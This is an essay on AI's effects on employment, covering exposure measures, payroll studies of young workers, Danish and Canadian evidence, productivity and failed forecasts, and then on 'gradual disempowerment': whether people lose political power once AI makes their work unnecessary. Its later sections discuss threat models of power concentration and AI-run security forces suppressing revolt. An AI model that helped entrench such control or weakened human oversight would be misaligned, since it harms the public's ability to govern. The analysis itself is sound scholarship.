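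Totals can also hide large changes in small groups, so economists have looked for effects in the occupations where AI should matter first.

### How economists measure exposure

Most studies start with a government list of the tasks in each occupation. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and the model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone and half if it would need extra software. Roughly,

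exposure = (tasks sped up by the model alone + ½ × tasks that also need extra software) / all tasks

If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, and a model could speed up eight on its own and another six with extra software, the job's exposure is 11/20, or 55 percent, because each of those six tasks counts as half.

A high score doesn't mean that employers use AI for the job, or that it replaces anyone. A teacher who plans lessons twice as fast may just teach better. The Anthropic Economic Index measures use more directly, by counting how many conversations with Anthropic's model Claude concern each task. It also separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model, but it covers only one company's customers, who may not be typical.

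### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It rose 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

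Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. It was therefore 19 percent lower in the exposed occupations than if it had grown as fast there as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

These young workers are too few to affect the totals much. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the exposed occupations. Closing the gap would have added at most about 1.2 percent to total employment.

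The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Employment also fell most in jobs where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude, and did not fall in the same way in jobs where they mainly work alongside it. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some junior work, but the three economists do not claim that AI caused the decline.

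There are several other possible causes. Interest rates started rising eight months before ChatGPT appeared, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made employers reluctant to train beginners. Pandemic school closures may also have left new graduates less prepared. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations made little difference. To test other explanations, the economists compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, after allowing for differences between them:

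| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The last figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. Allowing for education changes the estimate most, but the change is hard to interpret. If something else hurt graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is especially good at what colleges teach, allowing for education removes part of the effect the economists wanted to measure.

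Overhiring is a less convincing explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then lost all of that gain by November 2022. A correction for overhiring should have ended then, but the most exposed jobs lost about another 17 points.

A more serious concern is that the ADP firms may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health care and government. ADP's data also include few firms with under ten employees, so they could miss young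 people who found work at new small businesses. The decline in office jobs is probably real, but the 19 percent figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

### Denmark, France and Canada

Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workplaces adopted AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared changes among people who had adopted chatbots with changes among similar people who had not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the difference was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent.

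Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline. However, the records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. Comparing workplaces also can't detect effects common to all of them. If every employer hired fewer juniors because it expected AI to improve, the decline would look the same whether or not a workplace encouraged chatbot use.

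The Danish survey also found early signs of new tasks. About 17 percent of chatbot users whose workplaces promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent of other users. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other work.

Studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI remains modest, according to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury report. French firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais's survey of about 7,000 firms. But the Banque de France reported in May 2026 that, in a euro-area survey, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more tended to expect faster employment growth. This may be because firms that are already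 growing are more willing to invest in AI.

Canadian evidence points to a smaller role for AI. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They warned that some results reflected trends that began before AI was widely available, and that population changes and trade tensions with the United States made more recent trends hard to interpret. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI explained the decline.

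In the United States and Canada, hiring of young people has weakened while total employment has held up. The studies differ on how much of the weakness is due to AI, and the Danish and Canadian results give good reason to doubt that AI is the main cause.

### Output, productivity and the mix of jobs

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). About 61.8 percent of adults were working or looking for work (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026). The economist Carl Weinberg told clients that the report was "awesomely strong" because few people were left to hire. But hourly pay had risen 3 percent over the year while prices had risen 3.7 percent, and employers competing for scarce workers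 would normally have to raise pay faster than that.

The boom in building AI is also supporting employment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without it. He estimated that data centers alone had raised output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of their equipment is imported. Data centers and the accompanying rise in stock prices had together raised output by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These estimates come from one model, but they imply that unemployment could rise if AI investment collapsed, even if AI had not replaced any workers.

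Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". He told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. American output per hour grew about 2.1 percent a year over that period, or roughly 14 percent in all, so by his estimate nearly all of the growth had other causes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the recent pickup in productivity mostly predated generative AI. They thought most of the transition to AI was probably still ahead.

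Half a point, though small, may already be more than some skeptics expected. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by less than 0.7 points over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Furman's rough estimate includes productivity gains from extra equipment.

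The American labor share has also fallen, but most of its decline since 2000 happened before ChatGPT existed.

Another check is how quickly people are moving between kinds of work. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution and colleagues compared recent years with earlier computing waves in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Their index is

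change in job mix = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of workers now − share at the start|

The index is the fraction of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If clerks fall from 20 to 17 percent of workers and nurses rise from 10 to 13 percent, the index is 3 percent.

By mid-2025, the job mix had changed only about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread, dated from 1996. The faster change had started in 2021, before ChatGPT. But the internet's spread is an undemanding comparison. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2024) that the American job mix changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. This measure of the job mix also misses changes within an occupation, such as when a software firm keeps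 its senior programmers but stops hiring junior ones.

### Forecasts with dates

A few forecasts of job losses from AI and related technology have fallen due, and others soon will:

| Forecast | Due | Outcome so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | AI reads many scans well, but hospitals are short of radiologists | Mostly right about the technology, wrong about jobs |
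| The research firm Forrester, 2015: automation will cost 7% of US jobs, even after counting new ones | 2025 | Employment rose from 149 million to about 163 million | Wrong |
| The investor Kai-Fu Lee, 2017: AI will replace half of all jobs | 2027 | No widespread job losses | Not yet due, but very unlikely |
| Dario Amodei, 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | US unemployment is 4.0% | Not yet due |

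Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defends his view of the technology but not his advice to stop training radiologists. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that demand for radiologists had increased because AI lets them handle far more images. So far, radiology is more like cotton weaving in the early nineteenth century than farm work for horses.

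American unemployment was only about 4.3 percent in 2025, so there were not enough unemployed people to fill the millions of additional jobs that Forrester's defenders could say automation prevented.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a range of one to five years in May 2025. The earliest date has passed, but his forecast can't be shown to be wrong until May 2030. Reaching even 10 percent unemployment would take about 10 million more unemployed Americans than there were in November 2026. Young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen 11 percent, which is in the direction he predicted but far less than half. He said only that this *could* happen and gave no probability, so he could deny having been wrong even if unemployment stayed low.

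### What would point to a break

The most useful evidence would come from following the people employers did not hire. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs that 22- to 25-year-olds lost in exposed ones, and their total employment fell only about 2 percent. In a normal transition, many would-be junior programmers and clerks would find other work and catch up in pay by their thirties, much as young women found other jobs after AT&T automated its switchboards. If AI is causing a break from the past, the employment gap should spread to workers in their thirties and forties, and people who can't get into exposed occupations should stop finding work in less exposed ones.

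Pay in new occupations would show whether new tasks still protect workers. Earnings of the Danish workers who used chatbots and changed occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, though too few people switched to raise the average. People who switch may also be more ambitious to begin with. In earlier decades, new job titles tended to pay well for years while more people learned the skills. If AI learns new work almost as fast as people do, pay should rise only briefly after a new occupation appears, then fall as employers automate it.

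The labor share fell between 1987 and 2017 while employment grew, so a further slow decline would fit a normal transition. A break would look more like a rapid fall across many industries while productivity rose and real wages fell. American real wages fell in the year to November 2026, but Mihov said in July that productivity growth had slowed, so inflation is a more likely cause than automation.

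## Does a record about jobs and wages bear on forecasts of lost power?

The forecasts that failed were mostly about whether people would have work and what it would pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues, makes a forecast about control. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Customs and beliefs survive only if people pass them on. If AI can fill nearly all of these roles for less, whoever runs a firm or a government will have less reason to look after everyone else.

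People could lose power without any AI seizing it. A bank might replace its loan officers because its rivals have done so, and a ministry might let AI decide benefit claims to clear a backlog. As AI companies grow rich, they could lobby for more automation, and a government that depends on their taxes would find it hard to refuse. Each decision can be reasonable by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar argument, but applies the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegating decisions isn't enough to meet that definition, because people can delegate to surgeons and pilots, for example, and keep the ability to change the rules.

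*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* welcomes the attention to competition and institutions, but objects that these paths still depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. That may be true of some of them. But even if every AI system always obeyed its owner, people who own no AI could lose their bargaining power to people who own a lot of it. A few people would then rule, and most people would have no more say than if machines did.

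### Absolute and relative disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under *relative disempowerment*, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be richer than before. Under *absolute disempowerment*, they lose so much that they can no longer secure their basic needs or affect decisions about their own lives. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to "cattle in an industrial farm" (quoted in Jedlička 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*).

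The distinction resembles the two readings of Marx, in which workers lose either their living standards or only their share of income. But influence and income are different things, and people can become richer and weaker at once. Take an invented country:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Part from wages | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Part from government payments | $10,000 | $110,000 |
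| Share of government revenue from taxes on wages | 80% | 5% |

Suppose a country's households can buy twice as much as before. A general strike would once have cut off most of the government's revenue, but one would now barely reduce that revenue. The government could also take away more than nine-tenths of a household's income by ending one payment. Rising living standards therefore cannot refute a forecast of relative disempowerment. Nor can rising wages alone, because wages are only one source of influence.

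This makes the forecast harder to test than Marx's. National accounts report the labor share, but no agency publishes a measure of political influence. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried to measure it by comparing opinion polls with what the American government did on 1,779 policy questions. They found that average citizens' views had almost no effect after accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) replied that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine in ten of these questions, and that when the two disagree, the rich get their way only slightly more than half the time. The measure is disputed, but repeating it every decade would give some idea of whether voters were losing influence as AI spread.

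### Old forecasts about power

Marx did make a forecast about power, but he expected workers to gain enough of it to overthrow the owners. His reasoning relied on owners' dependence on workers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end. An owner who needs no workers has nothing to fear from a strike. Leontief expected workers to become redundant but assumed that their votes would still count.

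Among earlier predictions about automation, the 1964 warning from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution came closest to forecasting lost power. The committee said that machines were breaking the link between jobs and income, and that displaced workers would come to depend on "minimal and unrelated government measures" such as unemployment insurance and welfare. It called the unemployed "voiceless", urged unions to organize them, and warned that Americans might be letting a dehumanized society emerge by default.

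Although the committee predicted that people would depend on the state, it did not expect them to lose political power once the economy and the state no longer needed them. It thought automation could make fuller democracy possible, because people freed from dull work would have time to be active citizens. It wanted planning bodies under democratic control to direct the economy, and the government to regulate the pace of automation through licenses.

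The well-known list of failed forecasts includes no clear prediction that people would lose political power because machines had made them unnecessary, so we can't use it to estimate how often such predictions fail. But the past two centuries provide evidence about how ordinary people gained power as machines spread, and what that power depended on.

### Did people win power because they were useful?

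Skeptics point out that workers responded to mechanization by forming unions, winning the vote and using it to build welfare states, and that they could respond in the same way again. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and says governments could tax AI and give the money to people who lose their jobs. Such a tax might do less economic harm than taxing people, who may respond by working less.

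Duvenaud thinks the earlier victories depended on people being useful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he attributes democracy to competition between countries, not to moral progress. Educated voters made better soldiers and workers, so countries that offered schooling and the vote gained an advantage over their rivals. If AI does the work and the fighting, that advantage disappears.

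People might still vote, but their votes might decide less. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, whom Qureshi quotes, doubts that checks and balances built for human speeds will restrain people who command vast AI workforces. For example, a court that takes a year to rule can do little about an agency that rewrites its rules every day. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* warns that AI could change the balance of power between citizens and those with power over them, so democracies' survival so far may be a poor guide to their future.

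Oil states are the usual example of governments that do not need their people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, argues that states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman neglect their citizens because oil revenue funds the government, and that most of those citizens live in abject poverty. Venezuela has suffered terrible poverty, but most Saudi and Omani citizens live fairly comfortably, though they have little say in who governs them. The Gulf states are therefore a better example of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

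Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth weakens democracy. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway already had universal suffrage when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it has kept its democracy and a large welfare state. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway is only a partial test of whether people keep political power when their government doesn't depend on their work or taxes.

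### Why elites gave other people the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rich elites gave poor people the vote, even though the poor would then tax them, because they feared revolution and had no other way to make a lasting promise. A government can hand out money while crowds are protesting, but it can stop paying when they go home. Once the poor have the vote, they can keep the payments coming themselves. This explanation does not depend on the value of anyone's work.

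The table below applies their equations to an invented country. The poor make up 80 percent of the population, a revolution would destroy half of all wealth, and people value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's. The elite makes temporary payments only in years when revolution is possible.

| Arrangement | Yearly value to a poor person |
|---|---|
| Elite rule, no payments | $5,000 |
| Elite rule, payments; revolution possible one year in five | $5,480 |
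| Revolution | $6,250 |
| Elite rule, payments; revolution possible four years in five | $6,620 |
| Democracy | $7,000 |

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite has to offer the vote if the poor can threaten revolution only one year in five, because temporary payments are then worth less to the poor than revolting. If the poor can threaten it four years in five, the payments will rarely stop, and the elite can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany became fully democratic only after the military collapse of 1918, even though it had Europe's strongest labor movement in the late nineteenth century. Bismarck gave German workers social insurance in the 1880s, but parliament could not appoint ministers.

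The timing of reform elsewhere also fits. Earl Grey, who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831 after years of riots, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots broke out in Hyde Park a year before the reform of 1867, which gave many urban workers the vote. Swedish conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918, amid mass protests and with revolutions under way in Russia and Germany.

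Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events abroad to measure how threatened each country's elite felt. One more event raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75 percent, so a 5 percent chance would become about 8 percent. They found a similar but weaker link in a sample of up to 21 countries. Foreign revolutions may have led to reform by helping reformers within the elite win the argument, rather than by frightening the elite as a whole.

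In most of their tests, national income, schooling and industrialization explained little about when the vote spread. This fits poorly with Duvenaud's view that countries gained by empowering productive citizens. In Britain, mass schooling also came after many workers had the vote. Only 40 percent of ten-year-olds were in school in 1870, three years after the Second Reform Act, and nearly all were by 1900. Competition between countries could still have had an effect over a period too long for these tests to detect.

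In this theory, the poor win concessions because they could seize the elite's property, not because they could strike. That counts against the claim that they won the vote only because employers needed them. But they can seize property only if soldiers and police are unable or unwilling to stop them. In Germany in 1918, army units were in revolt too. If machines did the policing in the invented country, and a revolution would destroy two-thirds of the wealth instead of half, each poor person would get about $4,170 a year from revolting, less than the $5,000 they already have. The threat of revolution would disappear, so the elite would not have to offer anything.

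Aidt and Jensen's own model includes the choice to repress. The elite prefers to extend the vote if

cost of repression > yearly loss under democracy / (1 − value placed on next year's income)

If democracy would cost each member of the elite $1,000 a year, and they value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, they will share power only if repression would cost each of them more than $20,000. Cheaper surveillance and policing would therefore make democracy less likely. Explanations based on revolution depend on rulers needing people as soldiers and police, not on people's value as workers.

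### War, parties and changing values

Mass armies gave ordinary people another source of influence. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war raised the share of men who could vote by about three to four percentage points, though war did not predict the timing of major reforms. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2010) found that countries with mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than countries without them.

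The end of conscription is a useful test, because governments stopped needing most young men as soldiers. Britain stopped calling people up in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Both countries cut their top income tax rates steeply in the 1980s, as Duvenaud's argument might suggest, though governments had other reasons. But neither country took away the vote, and both now spend a larger share of national output on social programs than in 1980. People had lost only one source of influence, however, since governments still needed them as workers.

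Competition between parties may also have helped extend the vote. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 reform, perhaps hoping that grateful new voters would support them, but lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this hope was the motive, because the reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where the party was strong. They think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and wanted to control its details.

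British women won the vote in stages in 1918 and 1928. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this mostly to changing values, since the suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution. This helps the skeptics' case, because men with power shared it with people who could not have taken it by force. But votes for women did not threaten to move much wealth from rich to poor, and the owners of an AI economy would have far more to lose from sharing control.

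All these explanations concern how people gained the vote, but most people threatened by AI already have it. Keeping a right is usually easier than winning one, because parties compete for existing voters and courts protect existing laws. Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not test this advantage, because it assumes that an elite can never take the vote back. In practice, governments have sometimes done so. France introduced universal male suffrage after the 1848 revolution, then took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850.

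Retired people show that voters can have influence without working. Vlandas, in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, argues that older voters push governments toward good pensions and low inflation at the expense of growth and employment. Another article in The Political Quarterly replies that older people do not all want the same policies, and that low inflation also suited certain businesses. Even if Vlandas is right, pensioners' influence might not survive if governments no longer needed anyone's work. Governments still rely on working people, many of whom have retired parents and expect to retire themselves.

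Having the vote also does not guarantee a fair share of income. In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues note that the rich may capture a democracy, or politicians may serve the middle class instead of the poor. They find that democracy raises tax revenue but has no consistent effect on inequality.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička mainly objects that hardly anyone in these scenarios fights back. In both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), feedback only speeds up the decline. Jedlička argues that in real societies, people also notice harm, organize and change course. For example, the Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. Resistance to AI could be stronger, because many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals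 who may be better at organizing.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has strong worker protections, China's ruling party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. Within a country, people whose incomes depend on AI and people harmed by it could form separate political blocs. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. That could happen before the technology arrives, and a forecast of disempowerment might then help prevent disempowerment.

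This is a strong criticism of any scenario in which people passively accept their decline. The best reply is that resistance often fails, and its success depends on how much power people still have when they resist. Parliament responded to the Luddites by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and mechanization continued. The Swing Riots were part of the unrest that led to the 1832 Reform Act, but that act mainly benefited the middle class, and most farm laborers didn't get the vote until 1884.

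Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when a strike of nearly five months won them limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios still needed them to write scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, a similar strike might achieve nothing. *Position* makes a related argument for passing AI taxes early, before governments lose the incentive to do so.

Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. But rulers would have to build and deploy those forces while they still relied on people to pay for them, operate them and obey orders, which would give opponents time to stop them. Jedlička also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that survivorship bias may make past recoveries look too encouraging. Corrective feedback makes an uninterrupted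 loss of power less likely, but it does not guarantee that people will win the conflict.

### How far the record transfers

The record of jobs and wages is most relevant to the claim that AI will leave people too poor to meet their basic needs. Most people would have to lose their earnings first, and predictions of such a loss have failed for two centuries. But the history of wages will offer little guidance if AI is general enough to do new tasks as well as old ones, because living standards will then depend on what people own and what governments pay them.

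The record gives less reason to dismiss a forecast that labor's share of income will shrink, because that share has already fallen in the United States since 2000, without any mass loss of jobs. Americans have kept voting despite the decline, and turnout in the 2020 presidential election was the highest in more than a century. A falling labor share therefore does not automatically bring political exclusion, though high turnout does not show that people get what they vote for.

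Failed forecasts about jobs are almost no evidence about whether people who live comfortably could lose political influence. The history of democracy is more relevant, and it gives those who doubt such a loss a reasonable case, because established democracies have kept universal suffrage through the spread of computers and the end of mass armies. But their governments have always needed most adults to work and pay taxes, so this history cannot show what would happen if governments no longer needed that.

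Past recoveries are also a poor guide to whether a loss of power would be permanent. French voters regained real control after Prussia defeated Napoleon III in 1870, and West Germans regained theirs after the Allies defeated Hitler. Portuguese soldiers overthrew their country's dictatorship in 1974. In each case human soldiers brought the government down, and a government defended by machines might be much harder to remove.
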